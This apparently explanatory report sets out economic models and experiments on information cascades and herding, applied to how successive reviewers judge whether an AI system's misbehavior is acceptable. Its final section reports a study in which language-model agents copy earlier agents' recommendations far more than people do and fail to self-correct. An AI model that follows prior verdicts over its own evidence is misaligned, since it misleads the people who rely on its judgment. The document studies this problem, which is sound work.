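Bikhchandani and colleagues describe several other models in which learning is guaranteed but slow, including some with continuous choices. Someone watching a run of identical verdicts cannot tell whether learning has stopped or is just very slow. It is also impossible to tell from data whether a test produces overwhelming evidence once in a million times or never. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore treat the choice between bounded and unbounded evidence as largely a matter of modeling convenience. A guarantee about the long run is little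 help when there are only a few reviewers.

The guarantee also assumes that reviewers want the same thing. Smith and Sørensen (2000) let preferences differ and find another possible outcome, *confounded learning*, in which verdicts stay split forever but history no longer helps anyone decide. This can happen when the same evidence pushes people in opposite directions. Suppose some reviewers would release a highly capable system because it would be useful, while others would hold it back because it is so capable. An approval could then come from someone in the first group who found the system capable or someone in the second who found it weak. At some public belief, approvals are equally common whether the system is capable or weak, so reviewers learn nothing from further verdicts.

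AI reviews plausibly meet the condition of limited evidence, though more clearly for evidence that misbehavior is harmless than for evidence of harm. A system that behaves well in one test may still behave badly elsewhere, so evidence of harmlessness usually accumulates slowly. Evidence of harm can be much stronger, for example if the misbehavior has already injured someone. Ali's analysis covers the case where evidence of harm can be arbitrarily strong but evidence of harmlessness cannot. In that case, wrong approvals eventually get corrected, but wrong refusals can last forever.

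Strong evidence would make a permanent wrong approval less likely than the basic model suggests. But it would help little if only five or ten reviewers ever looked at a system, or if it appeared only after release. Reviewers may also suspect that an alarming result came from a faulty test, which limits how much weight they can give it. These are inferences about AI reviews, and the theorems do not establish how strong the evidence in real reviews can be.

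### Costly checking

In this version of the basic model, each reviewer chooses whether to run tests, at a cost. A correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. With p = 0.7, tests raise the first reviewer's chance of being right from 50 to 70 percent, so they are worth running if they cost less than 0.2.

Suppose the first reviewer runs the tests and approves. The second starts with a public belief of 70 percent, and an unfavorable result would only bring the odds back to even, where approving is as good as refusing. The second reviewer therefore gains nothing from testing, however little effort it takes, and approves without it. The third reviewer understands this, so learns nothing from the second approval and does the same. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this example to show that if testing takes even a tiny effort, a whole sequence can end up relying on one person's evidence. Later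 reviewers are right 70 percent of the time, compared with 75 or 84 percent when testing takes no effort, depending on the tie rule.

When tests take time or money, reviewers in a cascade produce no results for anyone to collect, whereas in the basic model, where tests are free, they still have results that someone could collect.

Graded verdicts do not solve this problem. In *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, Burguet and Vives (2000) studied people who see a noisy average of earlier predictions, decide how much to spend on private evidence, and predict an unknown quantity. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a simpler version in which each person sees every earlier prediction exactly. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of its error. The precisions of independent pieces add up, and a person's expected squared error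 is one divided by the total precision of their evidence.

Suppose people start with a precision of 1 and each extra unit costs 0.01. The first person does best to gather 9 units, which brings the precision to 10 and the expected squared error to 0.1. Their prediction reveals what they found, so the second person starts with a precision of 10. One more unit would reduce the error from 0.100 to about 0.091, a gain slightly smaller than the 0.01 cost, so the second person gathers nothing, and neither does anyone after them. The total precision stays at 10, even though predictions can take any value and the evidence is unbounded.

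Burguet and Vives proved that public information stops improving in this way if and only if the first small amount of evidence has a positive marginal cost. If the marginal cost starts at zero, everyone buys a little evidence and public precision grows without limit, though perhaps slowly. For example, if the cost rises with the square of the amount bought, precision grows roughly as the cube root of the number of people, so doubling precision takes eight times as many people. Burguet and Vives also found that when the marginal cost is positive and people later in the line matter almost as much as those at the front, individuals buy far less evidence than would be best for everyone.

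In *Herding with costly information*, Ali models people who differ in how much evidence costs them and who get it only if it could change what they do. When verdicts are graded so finely that any change in belief changes the verdict, the group reaches the truth if and only if, for any cost above zero, some people can get informative evidence, even weak evidence, for less. When people can only approve or refuse, weak evidence can't change their decision once the public belief is confident, so the group needs people who can get, at low cost, evidence strong enough to overturn whatever confidence the public belief has reached.

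Ali's proof also gives a level of public belief above which nobody tests. If the public belief is 99.9 percent, even a perfect test has only one chance in a thousand of preventing a mistake. So if a mistake does a thousand times as much damage as the cheapest test costs, nobody will test once the public belief is above 99.9 percent. In the example with p = 0.7, testing stops much earlier, at 70 percent, because the available tests are too weak to change the second reviewer's verdict.

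Asking earlier reviewers for their reasons takes effort too. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a version of the basic model in which a person can pay a small fixed amount to learn what a predecessor believed. Wrong cascades still occur, because at some point people do better to copy the predecessor's choice than to pay to ask about it. If this carries over to AI reviews, later reviewers could still copy verdicts when a developer has published all its test results, because they might not think the results are worth the effort of reading.

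Testing an AI system thoroughly takes specialist staff, computing power and access to the system, so reviews probably meet the condition of costly checking. A reviewer who expects to approve a system that others have already approved has little reason to pay for tests unlikely to change that decision. This is again an inference from the theory. In the models, reviewers also choose whether to test and pay for the tests themselves. An external evaluator with a contract to run certain tests will run them even if approval looks inevitable. Those tests will produce evidence, although the evaluator's verdict may still follow earlier ones.

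## Who sees whose verdict, and how the same evidence gets counted twice

In the models so far, every reviewer sees all the earlier verdicts and interprets them correctly. In the basic model, all their tests are also equally accurate. Changing any of these conditions can make the group's verdicts much better or much worse, and some changes that look like improvements do harm.

### A slightly better informed first reviewer

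Suppose tests take no time or effort, and everyone knows that the first reviewer's tests are right 71 percent of the time and every other reviewer's are right 70 percent of the time. If the first reviewer approves, the odds that the misbehavior is acceptable are 71 to 29. An unfavorable result from the second reviewer's tests would multiply those odds by 3/7, leaving them at about 1.05 to 1, so the second reviewer approves whatever their tests show. The third reviewer therefore learns nothing from the second approval and does the same.

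Everyone therefore relies on one person's tests and is right 71 percent of the time. If the first reviewer had been no better than the rest, late reviewers would have been right 84 percent of the time, or 75 percent if reviewers broke ties with a coin flip. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this the Principle of Countervailing Adjustment. When one person's information improves, the next person's choice tends to depend less on their own evidence, which leaves later people worse off. In this example, a better first reviewer helps late reviewers only if that reviewer is right more than 84 percent of the time. A published test result can have the same effect. If it is slightly more accurate than any reviewer's own tests and comes out before the reviews begin, even the first reviewer will ignore their own results.

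When people can choose when to decide, the best informed person may often go first, because those with the best evidence gain least from waiting to see what others do. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1997 model by Zhang in which nobody knows how good anyone else's evidence is. Everyone waits until the person with the best evidence decides, and then all the others immediately copy that choice.

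A developer usually tests its own AI system first and with the most access, so its verdict could have this effect even if it had only a small advantage over outside evaluators. This is an inference from the model, which also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Evaluators who thought a developer was too eager to release its system would give its approval less weight.

Unequal evidence can also help end a cascade. If reviewers differ in accuracy and each knows only their own, someone who refuses after a run of approvals probably has strong evidence, and later reviewers may do well to refuse too. Steven Callander and Johannes Hörner showed in 2009 that people who see how many others made each choice, but not in what order, should sometimes side with the minority. For example, if four diners are in one restaurant and one is in the other, the lone diner may be a local who arrived last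 and knew which restaurant was better.

### When people see only some of the others

*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008) models people who see only some of the earlier choices. Each person knows whose choices they see and the rule that determines what others see, but not what any particular predecessor saw. The group *learns* if the chance that the nth person chooses correctly approaches 100 percent as n grows.

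Learning fails if many later people see only a few early people. Acemoglu and colleagues call a finite group *excessively influential* if infinitely many later people have at least some fixed positive chance of seeing nobody outside it. For example, if every reviewer sees only the first three verdicts, the fifth reviewer and the millionth each have only those verdicts and their own tests to go on. Learning still fails if the tests sometimes produce overwhelming evidence, because most of those results never reach anyone else.

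Reviewers collectively learn the right verdict if no group of them is excessively influential and there is no limit to how strong a reviewer's evidence can be. This holds even if each reviewer sees only one earlier verdict. A reviewer can match their predecessor's accuracy by copying the verdict, and can do slightly better if their own tests are occasionally strong enough to justify overruling it. These small gains add up along a chain of reviewers and disappear only when the predecessor is almost always right.

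In this model, a small group that everyone sees is therefore less of a problem than one might expect, as long as people also see someone recent. Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal found in 1998 that a "royal family", a small set of people whom everyone observes, prevents learning, but the people in their model follow simpler rules. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that people who use Bayes' rule know that the royal family has influenced everyone else, and adjust the weight they give to its choices. The favorable result depends on that adjustment, which is difficult to make.

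When there is a limit to how strong any one person's evidence can be, learning fails in most of the usual arrangements, including when everyone sees all earlier choices, at most one earlier choice, or a random sample of fixed size. Suppose earlier verdicts became so accurate that a single one outweighed any test result. A reviewer who saw only one verdict would copy it, and would be exactly as accurate as the verdicts they might have copied. The same would be true of the next reviewer, so accuracy would stop improving.

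### Reviewers who see nobody

Acemoglu and colleagues also found an exception, in which a group with bounded evidence does learn. It requires that some people decide without seeing anyone else's choice. These people must appear at random and less and less often, but never stop appearing.

Suppose the nth reviewer has a one in n chance of seeing no earlier verdicts and otherwise sees all of them. On average, the number of lone reviewers among the first n is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That is 2.9 among the first ten, 5.2 among the first hundred and 7.5 among the first thousand, and it grows without limit. But the nth reviewer's chance of being alone falls toward zero as n grows, so almost every late reviewer can use what the lone ones revealed.

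Suppose p is 0.7 and reviewers trust their own tests at a tie. If the first two approve, both had favorable results, because the second reviewer follows their own tests whether or not they saw the first verdict. The public belief is then 84 percent, and any later reviewer who sees the record will approve. A refusal can come only from a reviewer who has not seen the record and got an unfavorable result. If the third reviewer refuses, the public belief falls to 70 percent, and the fourth will go by their own tests.

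A long run without refusals is also informative. The chance that reviewers 3 to 100 all approve is 7 percent if the misbehavior is unacceptable and 32 percent if it is acceptable. A hundred approvals in a row would bring the public belief that it is acceptable to about 96 percent. In the basic model, that belief would stay at 84 percent because reviewers in the cascade always approve.

It matters how quickly lone reviewers become rarer. If the chance of being alone were 1/n², there would be only about 1.6 lone reviewers on average, however long the line, and new evidence would stop arriving. If the chance stayed at one in ten, evidence would keep arriving, but a tenth of all reviewers would still be wrong 30 percent of the time, so the group would not meet the strict definition of learning. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a fixed schedule, such as isolating everyone in a prime-numbered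 position, fails for a similar reason, because the isolated reviewers never become more accurate, though they may help everyone else.

Learning in this way is very slow, since it takes about a thousand reviewers to get seven or eight independent verdicts. In a short line, it is better to put the lone reviewers first. If nine reviewers decide alone and the tenth sees all nine verdicts, the tenth does as well as the independent panel of nine described earlier. However, the third to ninth reviewers do worse than if they had looked at earlier verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such people "sacrificial lambs". They can arise without anyone planning it if looking up earlier choices takes a little effort. The first few people don't find the effort worthwhile and decide alone, until the record contains enough evidence to be worth consulting. This is the argument for blind reviewers, discussed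 later.

### Counting copies as evidence

The people in these models know which verdicts are copies. In real life, someone who sees ten approvals can easily assume that ten people checked. *Redundancy neglect* is the mistake of counting copied verdicts as independent evidence.

In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied an extreme form of this error. Their naive decision makers use Bayes' rule, but assume that each earlier choice reflects only that person's private evidence. Eyster and Rabin attribute this to limited attention, suggesting that people fail to think through how others reached their conclusions, rather than actively believing that others decided alone.

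In the basic model, this mistake changes reviewers' confidence but not their verdicts. At p = 0.7, rational reviewers who see ten approvals put the probability that the misbehavior is acceptable at 84 percent before looking at their own tests. Naive reviewers count each approval as a favorable test result and put the probability above 99.9 percent. Both groups approve and are equally likely to be wrong. But a rational reviewer's own tests could matter again after one new unfavorable result published for everyone, while a naive reviewer's could matter only after nine. The mistake therefore removes the fragility that Bikhchandani and colleagues saw as typical of cascades.

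When reviewers publish a probability instead of a yes or no, rational reviewers lose no evidence, but naive reviewers can still go badly wrong. Suppose tests vary in strength, so that any published probability could come from one person's finding alone. Each result here happens to have the weight of a test with p = 0.7. The first two results are favorable and the next four are unfavorable. The table shows each reviewer's estimate of the probability that the misbehavior is acceptable, first if everyone is rational and then if everyone is naive.

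| Reviewer | Own result | Rational estimate | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | favorable | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | favorable | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | unfavorable | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | unfavorable | 50% | 97% |
| 5 | unfavorable | 30% | 99.9% |
| 6 | unfavorable | 16% | over 99.99% |

The second reviewer's 84 percent already includes the first reviewer's result, so the third reviewer, who reads 70 and 84 percent as separate findings, counts that result twice. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. From the second reviewer on, the first reviewer's evidence gets half the total weight. The naive reviewers become more confident even though every result after the second points the other way.

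Eyster and Rabin simulated this with the unbounded test described earlier. In 11 percent of the naive sequences, the tenth reviewer gave the truth a probability of 5 percent or less, compared with 0.2 percent of the rational ones. Naive reviewers nearly always end up completely certain, so in about one naive sequence in nine they became certain of something false.

If a claim is false, a rational person with an even prior has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming at least 99 percent sure of it, whatever they have seen and whomever they have copied. To be that sure, they need evidence at least 99 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability of that evidence if the claim is true can't be more than 1, so its probability if the claim is false can't be more than 1/99. Cascades among rational people can therefore be frequently wrong only if the people in them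 are unsure, and rational copying alone can't explain a community that is often both certain and wrong.

Seeing what others chose never hurts a rational person on average, but it can leave naive reviewers worse off than people who know nothing. Someone who always answers "50 percent" is off by one half every time, while the naive group is eventually exactly right about eight times in nine and completely wrong otherwise. If the penalty is the squared error, the naive group does better, with an average penalty of 1/9 against 1/4. If the penalty is the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, the naive group's average penalty is still 1/9, but the penalty for always answering "50 percent" is only 1/16.

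People who keep collecting their own evidence can also make this mistake. Eyster and Rabin consider three reviewers who take turns indefinitely, running fresh tests each time. Any one of them would eventually find the truth by ignoring the other two. If they watch each other naively, there is some chance that all three become certain of the wrong answer.

Showing each reviewer only the immediately preceding probability can prevent this double counting. That probability already includes all earlier evidence, and the reviewer sees no other probability to add to it, so naive reviewers behave exactly like rational ones.

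### Milder mistakes

Few people are as naive as this, but Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, showed that a group can go wrong with only a little redundancy neglect. They assumed only that when a person's most recent predecessors all become more confident by some amount, that person's own confidence rises by somewhat more than that amount. This covers someone who treats the last ten verdicts as two independent pieces of evidence. If everyone reasons this way and nobody gives any earlier verdict negative weight, the group has some chance of becoming certain of the wrong answer, even if people greatly overrate their own evidence. In an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, discussed further in the next section, about a quarter of participants showed redundancy neglect.

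Eyster and Rabin illustrated the harm with doctors who can see which medicines earlier doctors kept using, but not whether the patients recovered. In one version, a good medicine cures 20 percent of patients and a bad one 10 percent. A doctor whose patient recovers keeps using the medicine, and later doctors copy that choice. On average, 63 doctors try a bad medicine before one of them rejects it, and 31 of them use it on at least two patients without switching. A rational doctor who sees how many others use the medicine should still drop it after six of their own patients in a row fail to recover, because its popularity may be due to a single recovery. A naive doctor who had seen 700 colleagues use it would keep prescribing it after hundreds of failures.

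The example was mercury, the leading treatment for syphilis from the 16th century to the early 20th despite its terrible side effects. Eyster and Rabin thought it very unlikely that the benefits outweighed the harm, but acknowledged that the historical evidence is inconclusive. They did not show that doctors used mercury because of redundancy neglect.

Reviewers who judge alone don't always correct the mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Aislinn Bohren in which a fixed share of people decide without seeing anyone else's choice, and the rest see all earlier choices but may misjudge how large that share is. If their guess is roughly right, they eventually choose correctly. If they greatly overestimate the share, they mistake copied choices for fresh evidence and may become certain of the wrong answer. If they greatly underestimate it, they treat even a long run of agreement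 as mostly copying, so a few dissenters can change their minds, and their beliefs never settle.

### When an earlier verdict deserves negative weight

Correcting for redundancy sometimes means counting a favorable verdict as unfavorable evidence. Eyster and Rabin's simplest case has four people. The first publishes an estimate. The second and third see it but not each other's, and the fourth sees all three.

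This could easily happen in an AI review. Suppose a developer's safety team reports a probability of 5/6, or odds of 5 to 1, that some misbehavior is acceptable. Two outside evaluators read this report, run their own tests separately, and each publish a probability of 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. A board with no tests of its own reads all three reports and sees that the safety team and both evaluators think the misbehavior is probably acceptable.

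Each evaluator started at odds of 5 to 1 that the misbehavior was acceptable and ended at 2 to 1, so each one's tests must have multiplied the odds by 2/5. The board should combine the team's evidence with both sets of tests, which gives 5 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 4/5, or a 44 percent probability that the misbehavior is acceptable. A board that treated the reports as independent would multiply 5 × 2 × 2 and get odds of 20 to 1, or 95 percent.

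In log-odds, the correct rule is

board's estimate = first evaluator's estimate + second evaluator's estimate − team's estimate.

The team's estimate is subtracted because both evaluators already included it, so adding their estimates counts it twice. If the evaluators had still published 2/3 but the team had published only 1/2, the board should have put the probability at 80 percent. If the evaluators' numbers stay the same, a more favorable report from the team means the evaluators' own tests went worse.

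Eyster and Rabin call this *anti-imitation*. They proved that, when people can recover all the relevant evidence from what they see, someone must anti-imitate if and only if this pattern of four people occurs. The pattern never occurs when people decide one at a time and everyone sees all earlier estimates, because the latest estimate contains all the evidence. It is common otherwise, for example when several people decide at the same time or when choices take a while to become public.

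When people decide in groups, their combined evidence can point the opposite way from their individual estimates. Suppose three reviewers each publish an estimate of 60 percent that some misbehavior is acceptable, and then three more, who have seen those estimates but not each other's, also publish 60 percent. The first three estimates together give odds of 27 to 8 that it is acceptable. Each of the second three should have started from those odds, so to end at 60 percent, or 3 to 2, they must have found evidence that multiplied the odds by 4/9. Combining the evidence from all six gives odds of 8 to 27, which is a little under a one in four chance that the misbehavior is acceptable.

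These calculations require the board to know exactly who saw what, and to trust that everyone before it reasoned correctly. If the evaluators had ignored the team's report, a naive board's answer of 95 percent would be right. If the board can't see the team's estimate, it can't separate the evaluators' own findings from what they took from the team, and has to guess. Eyster and Rabin also expected real people to find this kind of reasoning difficult.

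Approve-or-refuse verdicts reveal less. If the team and both evaluators have equally accurate tests, and reviewers trust their own tests at a tie, each evaluator's verdict still shows what their tests found, so three approvals reflect three favorable results. If the team's tests are even slightly more accurate than the evaluators', both evaluators will copy the team's verdict, and the three approvals reflect only the team's favorable result.

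## What people and language models do when they see earlier choices

Economists began testing the cascade models in the laboratory soon after 1992. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the basic model into a game in which players guessed which of two urns was in use. The urns held two kinds of ball, with one kind making up two thirds of the first urn and the other kind making up two thirds of the second. Six players took turns privately seeing one ball drawn from the urn in use and then announcing a guess to the others. Correct guesses earned money. The ball corresponds to private evidence with an accuracy of 2/3, and the guess corresponds to the verdict.

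As in the basic model, the third player does best to copy the first two guesses when they match, and most players did. In Anderson and Holt's main design, the early guesses favored one urn strongly enough to justify a cascade in 56 rounds, and a cascade formed in 41 of them. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn. The model predicts that one cascade in five will be wrong when balls are this accurate and players trust their own ball at a tie.

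In the remaining rounds, players did not always behave as the model predicts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that players whose ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time in Anderson and Holt's experiment. Nearly 5 percent of players whose ball agreed with the cascade also went against it, although the evidence gave them no reason to.

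### Long sequences break and reform

Six players are too few to show what happens after someone breaks a cascade, so Goeree and colleagues ran the game with 20 and 40 players in a row. They also tried weaker evidence that was right only 5/9 of the time. They counted a cascade as started when one urn was two guesses ahead, and as unbroken if every later player guessed that urn.

| Accuracy | Players in a row | Sequences | Cascade never broken | Cascade broken at least once |
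|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 111 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 78 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 52 |

Cascades formed in all 322 sequences, as the theory predicts, but only 25 lasted to the end. Usually a cascade formed, someone broke it, and another formed, sometimes on the other urn. Switches from the wrong urn to the right one were more common than the reverse.

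The cascades corrected themselves because the players who broke them usually had evidence against them. In 84 percent of breaks, the player's own ball contradicted the cascade. Suppose, using rates from Anderson and Holt's game, that a quarter of players with a contrary ball break the cascade, and 5 percent of players with an agreeing ball do. If the cascade is wrong, two thirds of players have a contrary ball, so about 18 percent break it. If it is right, only a third do, and about 12 percent break it. A break therefore multiplies the odds that the cascade is wrong by about 1.6, whereas seeing a contrary ball directly would double them. A player who follows the cascade also adds a little evidence for it, because that player might have broken it.

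Goeree and colleagues explained this behavior with *quantal response equilibrium*, a theory in which people make mistakes, make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and know that others do the same. If a player thinks urn A is right with probability π, the chance of guessing A is

1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π))),

where λ measures how sharply the player responds to the odds. At λ = 0 the player guesses at random, and as λ grows the player comes close to perfect rationality. After two matching guesses for A that reliably reflect the balls, a player with a contrary ball puts A at 67 percent and one with an agreeing ball puts it at 89 percent. With λ = 3.3, the first goes against the cascade 25 percent of the time and the second 7 percent, which is close to what Anderson and Holt's players did.

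Goeree and colleagues proved that in quantal response equilibrium every guess carries some information, and the public belief in the truth rises on average and eventually converges on the truth. A permanent wrong cascade is therefore impossible, but as in the unbounded-evidence models, convergence may take a long time. When players had the better evidence, 13 percent of cascades stayed unbroken whether the row had 20 players or 40. The sample is only 20 sequences, but if players had kept breaking cascades at a steady rate, far fewer would have survived the longer row. The theory predicts that players break cascades less often as the crowd's record grows, because they expect to lose more by going against it.

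The theory fit the data better when Goeree and colleagues assumed that players gave too little weight to what they believed before seeing their own ball, an error called *base rate neglect*. Players who make this error rely too much on their own evidence, which helps the group learn somewhat faster.

### How much evidence it takes to change someone's mind

One game in one laboratory could be unusual, so Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled the data from 13 experiments of this type. He worked out from the data how often a player's own evidence was wrong in each situation, without assuming that players reason in any particular way. He then checked whether players went against their own evidence when doing so would have earned them more.

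In most cases, players did not follow others against their own evidence when doing so was the better choice. To be right as often as possible, a player should go against their own evidence as soon as the odds against it pass 1 to 1, but the average player waited until the odds passed 2 to 1.

This caution costs the individual money but can help those who come later. Suppose all reviewers in the basic model required odds of 2 to 1 before going against their own test, and everyone knew it. If the tests had an accuracy of 0.6, a third reviewer with an unfavorable result would face odds of only 3 to 2 in favor after two approvals, and would refuse. That verdict would reveal the third test result to later reviewers, and a cascade would need a lead of three verdicts instead of two. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade would fall from 31 to 23 percent. With an accuracy of 0.7, the odds after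 two approvals would be 7 to 3, enough to persuade the third reviewer, so the caution would make no difference.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people rely on their own evidence more than they would if they followed the rational model. This makes pure cascades rarer and easier to break, but it doesn't stop herding. Players in the long sequences still agreed with each other much of the time, and after a break they usually began agreeing again.

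People also make the opposite mistake. The experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker mentioned earlier asked each participant to estimate the sum of all the private numbers given out so far, including their own. When people estimated one at a time and saw every earlier estimate, they only had to add their own number to the latest one. The quarter who showed redundancy neglect counted some earlier numbers more than once. When four people estimated at the same time, the right answer often required subtracting an earlier estimate, as in the example of the board reading three reports. Participants subtracted in 35 percent of the cases where the need to do so was clearest, and in 16 percent overall.

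The same person can make both mistakes, trusting their own evidence too much when two people disagree with them and treating twenty people who agree with each other as twenty independent opinions. The urn games mostly test the first situation. A late reviewer of a widely approved AI system would be closer to the second, though nobody has run either experiment with such reviewers.

### Rewards for agreement, and professional players

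The basic game rewards players only for accuracy. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated it and added a version that rewards conformity, because people in some real proceedings have a reason to make their reports match others'. They observed substantial cascades. When conformity is rewarded, a player may repeat the majority's guess without believing it.

Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated cascades from herds by measuring players' beliefs as well as their choices. Each player's private evidence could take any value on a scale, and before seeing it, players said how strong it would have to be for them to pick one option over the other. A player is in a cascade if no evidence could reach the cutoff they name, and only in a herd if evidence could reach it but they end up choosing the same as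 everyone else. Reviewers of AI systems could likewise state, before running a test, which result would make them refuse approval.

Most participants in these games are students. In *Information Cascades: Evidence from an Experiment with Financial Market Professionals* (2007), Alevy, Haigh and List compared more than 1,500 decisions by traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and a control group of students. The traders were better at judging the quality of the information in other people's choices, and it made no difference to them whether the game was about winning money or avoiding losses. However, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that professionals follow other people's mistaken choices over their own evidence. The experiment used an urn game in which the accuracy of the evidence was known, and the traders' skill may not carry over to reviews where nobody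 knows how accurate the tests are.

### When the evidence is already public

In cascade models, a visible choice is a poor substitute for the evidence behind it, so choices should add nothing when everyone can already see the evidence. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Through Imitation* with two groups that made repeated decisions. Both groups had access to the same public data, and one could also see others' past choices. Those choices contained no information about the right answer beyond what was in the data, but the people who could see them made the best choice more often.

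Agranov and colleagues had listed several reasons to expect the opposite, including herding, information overload and the temptation to let others do the work. A likely explanation is that people find data hard to interpret, so those who read it badly gain by copying those who read it well. This qualifies the comparison in the basic model, which assumes that people who see all the evidence use it perfectly. If test results are long and technical, hiding other reviewers' verdicts could make judgments less accurate even when all the results are published. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy experts would lose.

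### Refused kidneys and other field evidence

Outside the laboratory, the hardest problem is that people who make the same choice may have seen the same thing. On the waiting list for kidney transplants in the United States, for example, the patient at the top gets the first offer of an available kidney. If that patient refuses, the offer goes to the next, and a patient far down the list can tell that everyone above has refused.

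In *The Sound of Silence*, Juanjuan Zhang (2010) found strong evidence that patients took other patients' earlier refusals of a kidney as a sign that it was bad, and became more likely to refuse it themselves. Bikhchandani and colleagues count this as a life-and-death case of social learning in which patients refused good kidneys because others had. Zhang concluded that these refusals left kidneys poorly used despite a constant shortage.

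But a kidney that ten patients refuse may be a bad one. Doctors may see a flaw in the medical file that is missing from the researcher's data, and that flaw alone would produce a long run of refusals even if no patient considered the others' choices. Zhang dealt with this by building a model of each patient's decisions over time, in which patients also learn from refusals, and estimating it from the recorded choices. The reasons for earlier refusals could distinguish the two explanations. A patient who learns from others should discount a refusal by someone who was a poor match for the kidney, because it reveals little about the kidney's quality. If patients react only to a flaw in the file, it shouldn't matter who refused before them. Nobody assigned refusals at random, so the conclusion depends on how well the model describes what patients knew.

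The list doesn't show whether an earlier patient refused a kidney because of travel plans or because the kidney was damaged. Zhang also used the model to simulate a policy in which patients learn the concerns behind earlier refusals, and found that they would have made better use of the kidneys. Although this was a simulation and not a trial, it is the closest field result to the comparison between showing people earlier verdicts and showing them the evidence.

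In field experiments, researchers can avoid the problem of shared information by creating the earlier choice themselves. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments on hiring which found that employers took long unemployment as a sign that other employers had turned the applicant down. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen items a single positive rating and found that it set off herding. Because the rating was assigned at random, shared knowledge of the items' quality could not explain why later ratings followed it.

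### Music Lab

The best-known experiment of this kind is Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Visitors to an online market could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In eight separate copies of the market, or "worlds", visitors saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In a ninth, they saw no counts, so its downloads show which songs people like when they choose independently. Comparing the other eight shows how far a song's success depends on who happened to arrive first.

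The counts made success more unequal and less predictable. A song could become a hit in one world and do poorly in another. The effect was stronger in a second version of the experiment, where the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of in a random grid. Visitors then saw the most popular songs first, and they sampled fewer than four songs on average.

Later work was more reassuring. In 2008, Salganik and Watts found that songs with strong appeal could recover from a bad start. In 2022, Arnout van de Rijt reanalyzed the original data and found that as choices accumulated, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal more closely.

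These counts differ from the verdicts in the basic model. Visitors could play any song and judge it for themselves, so the counts gave them no evidence about a song that they couldn't get from a few minutes of listening. Their choices were also a matter of taste, with no right answer. A popular song may have drawn listeners because it was easy to find or because people enjoy what others enjoy. Music Lab shows that early choices can influence later ones, but it doesn't show that people ignored private evidence.

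### The same experiment with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated Music Lab with language models in place of people. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could know them from its training, and used only titles and lyrics. Each simulated listener, or *agent*, got an invented age, sex, country and taste in music. It saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation was added to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

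Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models separately. For each model, they ran one world of 1,440 agents who saw no counts, eight worlds of 720 agents each who saw counts beside titles in random order ("weak influence"), and eight more where the titles were also sorted by count ("strong influence"). In total, they ran 168,480 agents.

Their main measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares each song's share of the recommendations in a world with its share when agents chose independently. For each song, the share in the influenced world is multiplied by the natural logarithm of that share divided by the independent share, and the results are added up. The total is zero if the shares are identical. If two songs split the recommendations evenly under independent choice, a split of 80 to 20 gives a divergence of 0.19 and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.37.

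All 13 models diverged from their own independent judgments under both weak and strong influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as the people in Music Lab under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. The models varied widely. Under strong influence, OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far as people.

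To see how much early choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues compared two predictors of a song's later success, its share among the first 30 agents in the same world and its share when agents chose independently. The table gives the correlations under strong influence, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Match with the first 30 choices in the same world | Match with independent choices |
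|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The first column compares early choices with all later ones, and the second compares whole worlds. In the last two populations, later agents reproduced almost exactly whatever ranking the first 30 set. Under weak influence, independent appeal predicted people's later choices much better than the first 30 visitors' choices did. For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor.

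Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's test for self-correction. They split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked whether the later half agreed better with independent appeal. Among people, the later half agreed better in 15 of the 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among language models, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The worlds ended after 720 agents, so we can't tell from them whether correction would come later.

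More capable models were less susceptible. Hashemi and colleagues measured capability with a published index that combines several benchmarks, and found a rank correlation of −0.85 between a model's score and its divergence under strong influence. Under weak influence the correlation was −0.55, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Models that reason at length before answering also diverged less, by a factor of 2.4 under weak influence and 3.2 under strong influence. These models also scored higher on the index, so the data can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. The less susceptible models still didn't reliably correct themselves.

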